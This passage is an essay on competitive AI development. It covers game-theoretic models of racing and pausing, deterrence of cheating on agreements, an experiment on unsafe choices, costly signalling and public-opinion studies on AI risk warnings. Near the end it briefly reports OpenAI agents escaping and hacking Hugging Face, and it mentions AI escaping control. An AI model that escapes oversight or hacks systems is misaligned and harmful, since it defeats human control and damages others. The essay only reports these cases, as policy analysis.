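That result assumes that each firm knows its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then allow each firm to suspect that the other will never stop, no matter what happens. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. The table applies their formulas to the same example, with news taking two years on average to arrive.

| Trust in the rival | What happens |
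|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms always race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop together or race forever, but neither will stop first |
| Above 17% | Stopping first can be worthwhile, so two rational firms are less likely to race forever |

At 50 per cent trust, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most about 4 per cent. If news is instant, a firm needs about 5 per cent trust to stop first. The thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in this example. Lowering the hazard from 1 to 0.6 a year raises that 5 per cent to 13 per cent, so firms that see less danger need to trust each other more before they stop.

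The sooner firms learn that a rival has stopped, the more attractive it is to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But faster news also makes it less risky to cheat on an agreed stopping date by continuing until the rival has visibly stopped. If both firms do this, neither stops. Slow news discourages such waiting, because a firm would have to stay in a dangerous race for a long time before it could confirm that its rival had stopped.

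More transparency can therefore do harm before it helps. At 8 per cent trust, the firms can stop together if news takes more than 2.3 years on average to arrive. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, they always race to disaster. If it arrives faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile. In this example, the problem arises only when trust is between roughly 7 and 12 per cent, so it is a weak argument against transparency in general and a better one for combining inspections with signals that build trust.

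Earlier models could not capture how rivals respond when one side slows, because developers in them make a single decision and can't react to each other. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman have competing teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that in this earlier model, knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, news that a rival has stopped can help because the other firm can stop in reply.

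Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) keep the single decision but add market structure, and find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed. In Gan's model, each new company instead brings its own compute, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two companies to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four.

### Pauses that companies can reverse

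Real companies can resume after a pause. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) account for this by letting two firms change speed at any time. In their model, safety research advances steadily in the background, and disaster is possible only while the most capable AI system is ahead of it. Firms that pace themselves advance exactly as fast as safety research.

Whether they do so depends on the hazard they would face by racing:

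- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms can't sustain pacing.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full development speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research can therefore make cooperation possible at much lower levels of danger, as well as making the models safer.

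In the middle range, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about alone. But the loss from trying may be small. In one of the paper's examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing. The leader ends up only about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start, so a modest penalty for racing might be enough to persuade it to slow down.

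Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If rivals see a model only when its developer releases it, a firm can build a larger lead before they respond. In part of the middle range, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay between building and releasing a model is short enough. This supports Amodei's proposal that companies assess and report on models they use internally. The earlier warning about transparency does not apply here, because each firm knows the other is rational.

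### The prize and the shared danger

Competition speeds up development because a company that arrives early may win a commercial prize, such as market leadership, and because each company bears only part of the danger it creates for everyone. Gan compares these causes by asking how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a company will accept the delay.

If one rule covers all three companies, a month is worth waiting if it removes 0.0025 of hazard, just enough to offset a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month. A racing company requires

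3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 = 0.0825

which is 33 times as much. The factor of three appears because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds. The 0.075 is the value of a better chance at the prize. The table shows what happens when Gan removes one cause or both.

| What drives the companies | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The prize and ignored danger | 75% |
| Ignored danger only | 12% |
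| The prize only | 33% |
| Neither, as under a common rule | 6% |

Removing the prize closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39 per cent if companies already count all the danger. The average of the two is 65 per cent, which falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent. No single percentage describes how much of the race is due to the prize, because the prize and the uncounted danger reinforce each other.

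These shares also depend on how Gan set up the model. Gan assumes that companies spend half their compute on capability research, then makes the prize important enough to explain that choice. This method would count any other motive for speed, such as a chief executive's belief that rivals would be less careful, as part of the prize.

Requiring more safety research does not remove either cause. If every company has to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 per cent, because companies also raise the share they spend on capabilities from 50 to 75 per cent. The White House Accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, and for the same reason Gan expects it not to slow the race.

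If companies immediately published all their capability research, both causes would disappear. Each discovery would advance everyone's models equally, so no company could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger from its own discoveries. This is another argument for the openness in *Plan A*. The argument is weaker if companies publish late or keep some research private, and publishing in only one country could help foreign rivals catch up.

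### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, model two states that each choose whether to race to develop superintelligence or to pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They argue that the common assumption that each country would gain by racing, even if all would be better off pausing, is true only if governments think a catastrophe would be mild enough compared with the rewards of winning.

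A simplified version shows how the argument works. Suppose that the states are equally advanced, that winning safely is worth 1, and that losing is worth nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning eventually, which is worth 0.5. A state that races against a paused rival and is sure to win gets

0.85 − 0.15C

where C is the harm from a catastrophe, measured against the value of winning. Pausing is better if C is more than about 2.3. No treaty has to punish the state for racing, because the danger is already a sufficient reason not to.

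The result is less favourable if the rival might race anyway. Pausing could then give the rival victory without removing the danger, so C may have to be higher before a state will pause alone. Roussel and colleagues identify four situations:

- When the feared harm is low, both states race.
- When it is higher, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so.
- When it is very high, both pause regardless.
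- When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the weaker state races to overtake it.

A smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, and so can doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent risk on surveys in which many researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of very bad outcomes. With the 5 per cent median from AI Impacts instead, C in the simplified version would have to exceed 9. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would kill everyone might readily accept that figure, but a government focused on military rivalry might not. Roussel and colleagues say the room for a moratorium currently seems limited, but they think it is growing as people become more worried.

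### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Two governments that want a pause still have to deter each other from cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances without being caught gets 3.2, and its rival gets 0.6. If inspectors discover the advance in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both get 1.

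If q is the chance of being caught in time, the expected payoff from cheating is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2. Complying is better once q reaches 32 per cent, so inspections can deter cheating even when they are far from certain to detect it. But at that level, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. This level of monitoring is enough only if both governments weigh the outcomes roughly as Gan assumes.

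Inspectors also have to find the secret programme before it catches up with the leader's paused models, and they have less time to do so as compute grows. This requires more intensive monitoring, and eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs what the countries gain from cooperating. The table shows when that happens in a planned 36-month pause.

| Assumption | Last month when the agreement can hold |
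|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement is safe for the whole pause, because after month 31.8 the planned restart would come before a cheater could catch up. *Plan A* calls for a five-year pause, which would be much harder to sustain if compute kept growing. Limiting new chips would address this problem by keeping a secret programme's supply of compute from growing.

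An agreement between near equals is harder still. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. A race can also be too dangerous for deterrence to work. If it carries the 80 per cent risk from Gan's scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can then last only until month 10.4.

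Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The example also assumes that a country gains a decisive advantage as soon as it overtakes the other's paused models. In the underlying scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes them, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. If all that matters is who reaches the most advanced AI first, cheating by the follower is much less of a threat.

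### An experiment on falling behind

These models assume that people calculate their best response. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave in a simple race. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people recruited online.

Participants played in pairs, with each player representing a company. In every round they chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round from then on. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, but could lose everything earned in the game. This risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

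The experiment did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, but patterns found this way are weaker evidence because some will appear by chance.

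The clearest pattern was imitation. In the main analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled after the opponent did. In a separate analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.057).

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). By contrast, among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

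The game also differs from AI development in that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and two players who both chose Unsafe earned more in each round than two who both chose Safe. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would hold back when a rival's recklessness could also destroy them, which is the situation Fudenberg and Koh describe. Players had no way to agree to stop either, so the experiment did not test whether one side's pause would lead the other to follow.

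## What a call for restraint tells others, and when it is believed

The players in that experiment couldn't talk to each other, but real companies and governments can. One of them can say publicly that AI is advancing too fast and ask everyone to slow down. Others will use such a call to judge both the technology and the speaker.

### Four conclusions that listeners may draw

A listener may conclude from a call for restraint that AI is dangerous, that it is powerful and therefore worth building first, that the speaker is about to slow down, or that the speaker wants rules that hurt competitors. Different people can draw different conclusions from the same speech. The table shows plausible reactions.

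| Listeners conclude that | Public | Investors | Rivals | Governments | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | Supports limits | Expect regulation and lawsuits | Are more willing to stop if others do | Regulate | Slows it |
| AI is powerful and worth winning | Hopes for cures, fears for jobs | Put in more money | Speed up | Fund national programmes | Speeds it up |
| The speaker will slow down | Trusts the speaker more | May prefer a competitor | Either follow or try to overtake | See less need for laws | Could go either way |
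| The speaker wants rules that hurt competitors | Discounts the warning | May expect a protected market | Oppose the rules | Hesitate to act | Mostly leaves it as it is |

The first two conclusions are hard to separate, because an AI that could end civilisation could presumably do many other things too. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that executives who describe AI as immensely powerful reinforce the idea that only a few companies can build it safely. Describing AI this way helps them raise money but frightens consumers. The article cites a poll in which only 26 per cent of American voters viewed AI positively. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Amodei doubts that warnings are the main cause of this low opinion and blames a decades-old distrust of companies and governments.

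The simplified race between two states in the previous section shows how the first two conclusions can conflict. If the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent, a state in that race prefers a mutual pause when the harm from a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times the value of winning. Suppose a government puts this ratio at 3, so it is willing to pause, but a speech then convinces it that winning is worth twice as much as it had thought. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the government would rather race unless the speech also raises its estimate of the risk above 20 per cent.

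Foreign governments may also treat a company's description of its models as evidence of national power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research showing that Chinese military researchers who reacted to AlphaGo, a Go-playing system built by Google DeepMind, consistently connected the company's abilities with the power of the American state. Even official steps towards restraint can have this effect. If the US government announced special rules for weapons derived from AI, adversaries might conclude that such weapons were coming.

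AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* draws the most cynical conclusion. It points out that executives, including Elon Musk, signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a moratorium and then didn't observe one. It suggests that they may have wanted to distract politicians from existing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. But the letter asked all labs to stop together, so a signatory who kept going alone wasn't necessarily insincere. The heads of several much larger technology companies have also mostly dismissed the risk of extinction, which would be odd if warning about it were obviously good for business.

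### The value of a call

The formula for the value of a call in the first section treated the resulting pause as a single policy. It is more useful to separate well-designed pauses from badly designed ones:

value of a call = (change in the chance of a good pause × its value) + (change in the chance of a bad pause × its value) + value of other reactions

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a good pause was worth 1 unit. Suppose that a badly designed one, which stops safety research and ends in a rush, loses 2 units. A campaign that raises the chance of the good pause by five percentage points and of the bad one by two is then worth

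0.05 × 1 − 0.02 × 2 = 0.01 units

before counting other reactions. A good future was worth 100 units in that example, so if the campaign leads a rival to speed up, and this raises the chance of catastrophe by one in 10,000, the whole benefit is gone. If it instead prompts companies to do more safety research, and this lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 1,000, the reaction is worth ten times as much as the campaign's effect on policy.

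### How much words alone can show

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without giving anything up, whether or not it is sincere. In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Little asks why anyone would listen to a speaker who they know is trying to change their mind. One answer is that the two may want the same thing. Two companies that both want to stop together have good reason to tell each other the truth. But a company that plans to keep racing also benefits if its rivals slow down, so it too has a reason to say it wants to stop.

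An example with invented numbers shows how much a listener can learn. Suppose that the listener initially thinks a speaker is equally likely to be sincere or self-interested. If 80 per cent of sincere speakers and 60 per cent of self-interested ones would call for restraint, then after hearing the call, the listener should put the chance of sincerity at

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 57 per cent

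Now suppose that the speaker does something expensive instead, which 60 per cent of sincere speakers and 10 per cent of self-interested ones would do. The chance of sincerity rises to

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 86 per cent

The act is more convincing than the speech, even though fewer sincere speakers would choose it, because self-interested speakers are much less likely to do so. If the speaker makes the speech but passes up the chance to act, the estimated probability that they are sincere falls to about 37 per cent, assuming the two choices are independent within each group.

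The result also depends on what the listener already believed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that nobody can read Amodei's September essay neutrally, since admirers will see responsible leadership and sceptics will see salesmanship. In the example, the speech would move an admirer from 90 to 92 per cent and a sceptic from 10 to 13 per cent, so they would disagree almost as much as before. The expensive act would move the sceptic to 40 per cent. Many expert listeners probably start out sceptical. In Axios' *Expert survey* (2023), 56 per cent of computer science professors at leading US research universities called AI executives somewhat or extremely disingenuous in their calls for regulation.

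A claim can also become less informative as more people make it. MIT IDE describes a hiring platform where workers could mark themselves as available for at least 30 hours a week. At first, this helped employers find workers with spare time. Eventually 88.6 per cent of workers had marked themselves this way, however busy they were, and they were barely more likely to accept invitations than workers who claimed to have less time. Calls for restraint could become less informative in the same way. Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. If every chief executive supports pacing in principle, their support doesn't help a listener tell which of them would actually slow down.

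Even if listeners are certain that a speaker is sincere, they learn only that the speaker thinks AI is dangerous. How strongly that belief counts as evidence of danger depends on what the speaker knows.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is an act whose cost a sincere actor can bear more easily than an insincere one. The 2023 study *Decoding Intentions* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI. It distinguishes four kinds of signal, which differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later.

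| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does later conduct matter? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a sender who breaks the promise pays | A public promise to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building large testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Accounting for the use of AI chips year after year |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can recover the cost | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

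Tying hands is attractive to an honest company because it faces no penalty as long as it keeps its word. But the promise means little unless outsiders can tell when it has been broken and are willing to punish the company. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the promises they had made to the US government. Scores ranged from 13.3 to 83.3 per cent. The paper recommends that future promises be clearly defined and publicly verifiable.

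In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) tested how convincing each kind of signal is. He asked 1,707 American adults to imagine that one country had threatened another with war over territory. Each participant read about one kind of signal, which cost the threatening country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, then rated how likely that country was to carry out its threat. The table shows the average ratings, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

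| Kind of signal | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three kinds, a low-cost signal was no more convincing than a free one. People may have taken a small sacrifice as a sign that the country was unwilling to make a larger one. Only reducible costs made a signal more convincing even when they were low. Instalment costs were the least effective, and the difference between free and high-cost instalments was not statistically significant. The ratings are best compared within each row, since even the free signals got quite different ratings depending on the wording.

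The experiment involved threats between imaginary countries, so it is only indirect evidence about promises by AI companies. Still, it suggests that small gestures, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research, may do little to persuade people who doubt the company. A large deposit that the company would get back after keeping its promise might do more.

An act that costs a company money can still send a mixed message. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at hacking. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, the company published a 244-page report on the model and gave access only to selected technology partners, so they could strengthen their defences first. Anthropic presumably gave up substantial revenue, which is evidence that it takes the danger seriously. But the company also told investors and rivals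 that it had built its most capable model yet, and holding back a finished model doesn't show that a company would stop building the next one.

### Promises about power that nobody has yet

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reassure countries that fear it will use advanced AI to dominate them. They discuss restraint in using AI, not in building it. They suppose the United States might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to get its way against every other country indefinitely. A country that expected this might attack first, so the United States would want to show that it would not abuse its power.

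They identify two reasons why such a promise is hard to believe. The first is that power may shift, so a loss that seems large today may be trivial compared with what the country could later gain by breaking its word.

An example based on their model, with invented numbers, shows the problem. Suppose an aggressive state would gain 100 units by dominating its rival, a restrained state would gain nothing by doing so, and either would lose 20 in a war now. A restrained state would spend up to 20 on a sunk-cost signal that prevented the war. An aggressive state would spend up to 120, because the signal would prevent the war and let it dominate its rival later. It can therefore match anything the restrained state would spend, so the rival learns nothing from the signal.

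A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the penalty is at least 100, even the aggressive state has no reason to dominate its rival, and a state that keeps its word never incurs it. But it is hard to find a penalty that large and someone able to enforce it against such a powerful state.

The second problem is that intentions can shift. A new government may be more aggressive than the one that made the promise, or the same leaders may change once they have more power. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if it were dominated and 20 if it went to war. The rival should attack if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the restrained state will become aggressive, even if it is certain that today's leaders are sincere.

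Both problems apply to companies that promise to slow down. Karpf notes that Anthropic describes its potential market as worth $30 trillion. A $10 billion deposit would be enormous for most companies, but it is only one three-thousandth of that. Anthropic's intentions have also changed. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause, and its new policy promised only to match competitors' safety efforts, as The Next Web reports. The original promise may have been sincere, but a rival would still have been unwise to rely on it.

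The argument against sunk costs applies less well to a pause, because it depends on the aggressive state having more to gain from being believed. A sincere company may have more to gain than a self-interested one, because it puts a higher value on avoiding a catastrophe, so it might accept a loss that the self-interested company would not. A pause is also easier to check than a promise about using overwhelming power, which can't be tested until somebody has that power. Inspectors can look for forbidden training while other companies still have time to respond.

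One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas could therefore work better for a pause. A country would house many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the country broke its promise. This is a reducible cost, and the owner can keep up the arrangement indefinitely because the chips remain useful. During a pause, the owner could still use them to serve customers. However, a government would have to trust the host with some of its most valuable equipment, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

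### Why reassurance is harder than making threats

Most research on costly signals is about threats. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that it is harder for a country to show that it is harmless than that it is willing to fight. A country that is growing stronger has good reason to behave well until it no longer needs to, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that it is harmless.

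Reassurance is also often risky for honest senders. A country that reduces its army to reassure one neighbour becomes more vulnerable to the others, and an AI company that slows down to reassure one rival may be overtaken by another. If this risk makes honest companies reluctant to send strong signals, they will send weak ones, which dishonest companies can easily copy.

Public promises may also be less binding than threats. Voters often punish leaders who back down from a threat, but experiments have found that they punish broken assurances less, or not at all. Many Americans might be pleased if their government broke a promise to China and gained an advantage. A company's customers could react the same way if breaking a promise gave them a better model.

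Finally, listeners may not know which of a company's principles a signal reflects. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will accept losses for some of its principles, but much weaker evidence that it would give up its lead to make AI safer, because that involves a different principle and a different loss.

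Yoder argues that an arms control agreement reassures a rival only if the country trying to reassure it gives up more than the rival does. Otherwise, a hostile country would sign it too. The same test may apply to companies that ask for regulation. Karpf complains that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, for example by requiring competitors to adopt testing practices it already has. Such rules may still be good policy, but asking for them reveals little about the company's motives. A leading company would be more convincing if it supported a rule that reduced its lead.

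### "We will if they will"

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh recount.

An offer to stop if rivals also stop could help slow the race. Rivals learn from it that the speaker is willing to stop but doesn't want to stop alone, so they need not assume that the speaker will race whatever they do. They don't learn this from an unconditional call for restraint.

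An offer to pause if rivals do too costs a company almost nothing when nobody expects them to agree. Suppose that pausing would cost a self-interested company $10 billion. If there is a 1 per cent chance that every rival agrees, the offer's expected cost is $100 million. If the chance is 50 per cent, the expected cost is $5 billion, and a company that didn't mean it would be far less likely to make the offer. Conditional offers therefore become more convincing as agreement becomes more likely.

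Two sincere offers to pause may also fail if each company waits for the other to stop first. Each would then see the other still building and might decide that the other's offer was a bluff. To avoid this, an offer should specify a date, which work would stop and how outsiders would check. It should also name the companies that have to agree, since a company can easily promise to stop if every developer in the world does, but that condition is almost impossible to meet.

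### Warnings from people who keep building

Critics often argue that executives who keep building AI can't really believe their own warnings. The strength of this argument depends on how likely a sincere executive would be to keep building. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an executive is initially judged equally likely to be sincere or self-interested, and that every self-interested executive would keep building. If 95 per cent of sincere executives would too, perhaps because they expect others to build AI anyway, then continuing to build lowers the probability that an executive is sincere only from 50 to 49 per cent. If only 30 per cent of sincere executives would continue, it falls to 23 per cent.

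Amodei gives a reason why someone who sincerely calls for restraint might still develop frontier AI. He thinks a careful company can start a "race to the top" by showing that safe practices are possible. When people choose to work at Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that this works best for a leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

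A listener can accept that Amodei is sincere and still doubt that Anthropic will slow down. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Anthropic did not delay its plans to go public. Rivals probably care more about what Anthropic will do than about what Amodei believes. If they see it building as fast as before, his warnings give them little reason to slow down.

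Amodei writes that if Anthropic stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". This would be a stronger promise if the company said what evidence would change its mind and let someone else judge whether it had appeared. Anthropic has moved in this direction by inviting independent evaluators to work inside the company. The arrangement places a continuing burden on the company and makes broken promises easier to discover. But Karpf objects that nobody can rely on evaluators whose access the company can revoke. He also expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company's staff will eventually apply for jobs there. The signal would be much stronger if legislation guaranteed the evaluators' access and independent funders paid their salaries.

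### Resignations

Employees who resign in protest avoid the charge that they profit from the work they warn about. They also give up a lot of money. Karpf reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was therefore better evidence of a genuine fear of extinction than signing a letter while still working there would have been. A resignation is weaker evidence if the person has already made a fortune or has a similar job waiting, and people often leave for several reasons.

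A resignation is weak evidence of whether the company will slow down, and it can make the company less careful. Suppose 40 people in a group of 100 would object to a dangerous project. If 20 of them resign, objectors fall from 40 per cent of the group to 25 per cent. Such departures are one way a company's intentions can shift, and rivals might reasonably trust its promises less afterwards.

Employees can avoid some of this harm by announcing in advance what would make them leave. At least one Anthropic employee has done so, listing a severe or wilful violation of the company's safety policy as a reason to quit. If enough important staff made the same commitment, the company would risk losing them whenever it broke its promises, which would make those promises more believable even if nobody ever resigned.

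## How calls for restraint change what people believe

The most reliable way to learn how a warning changes people's minds is to show it to a randomly chosen group and compare their answers with those of people who didn't see it. Researchers have tested warnings about AI catastrophe this way, though mostly on ordinary Americans and with news stories and articles rather than calls for a pause. Polls cover a longer period, but they can't separate the effect of the calls from the effects of everything else that has happened in AI since 2023.

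### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics think that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items as if for the New York Times.

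The extinction headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by about this much if a quarter of readers moved up one point and the rest didn't move. The table shows how the same headlines changed views of immediate harms.

| View of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
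|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely they are (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious they would be (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests (Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses). The fall of 0.42, which the critics would predict, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). It didn't reappear in the larger third experiment, whose result makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care much less about present harms, at least in the short run.

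Institutions could become distracted even if individuals don't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, notes that the experiments don't show what happens to political agendas, funding or regulators' attention. Unlike a survey respondent, a minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose between problems.

### Fear, hope and support for a pause

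Johanna, then a master's student at the University of Oxford, tested whether the tone of a warning matters by randomly dividing 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping control. One article covered only the risks, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

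The frightening article raised the share of people who rated the existential risk "extremely high" from 2 to 9 per cent. It also increased support for a six-month pause on some AI development more than the other two articles did. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them. However, readers found the frightening article less credible. Readers who felt more hopeful were less likely to support a pause, so a campaigner who tries to reassure people may lose some of the support that fear creates.

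These results are tentative. The study used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone could explain the differences, and Johanna acknowledges testing too many things without firm hypotheses. The dissertation was unpublished when Johanna shared the results.

People new to the subject may be the easiest to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's answers before and after the Harvard discussion in March 2026. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among those who knew little about the topic beforehand, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20 per cent lowered it. The study had no control group, and some of the rise may reflect what people thought the organisers wanted to hear.

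Frightening people about extinction may still be a poor way to get them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Of the six themes, jobs ranked highest on average, children second and existential risk last. This method only ranks messages against each other, so even the weakest could have persuaded many people. Several of the researchers also work for groups that campaign on AI, and the survey predates the alarming incidents of 2026.

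Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 letter, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. So a letter can get a lot of press coverage without leading many people to look into the subject further.

None of these studies shows how long the effects last, which matters because a change of opinion that disappears within days would have little effect on a law that takes a year to pass. Hoes and Gilardi excluded anyone who had taken part in an earlier experiment, so they never questioned the same people twice. Johanna's participants said they were more likely to read or talk about AI risk in the next six months, but Johanna did not check whether they did.

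### Who gives the warning

Warnings from AI chief executives may persuade people less than actual incidents do. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people reacted to a script about AI risk. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the script instead described the escape of OpenAI's agents, which had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about this, and many were horrified. The new script was persuasive to both liberals and conservatives.

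Engagious also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to the two versions at random, so the incident may not explain all of the difference. Participants in the first round supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A call for restraint might therefore win support for regulation without changing what people believe about extinction.

Distrust could explain why the executives' names had so little influence. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released in September, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted AI companies less were more likely to support slowing AI development. An executive who calls for outside regulation may therefore find supporters even among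 people who distrust the company.

Researchers don't know how a call for restraint affects the speaker's own reputation. To find out, they would have to show people the same call from different speakers, chosen at random, and then measure how much people trusted each one, which none of these studies did.

### What the 2023 signatories meant

Some people sign open letters they don't fully agree with, but readers may assume that every signatory agrees. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of the 2023 letter, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority didn't expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. One signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line".

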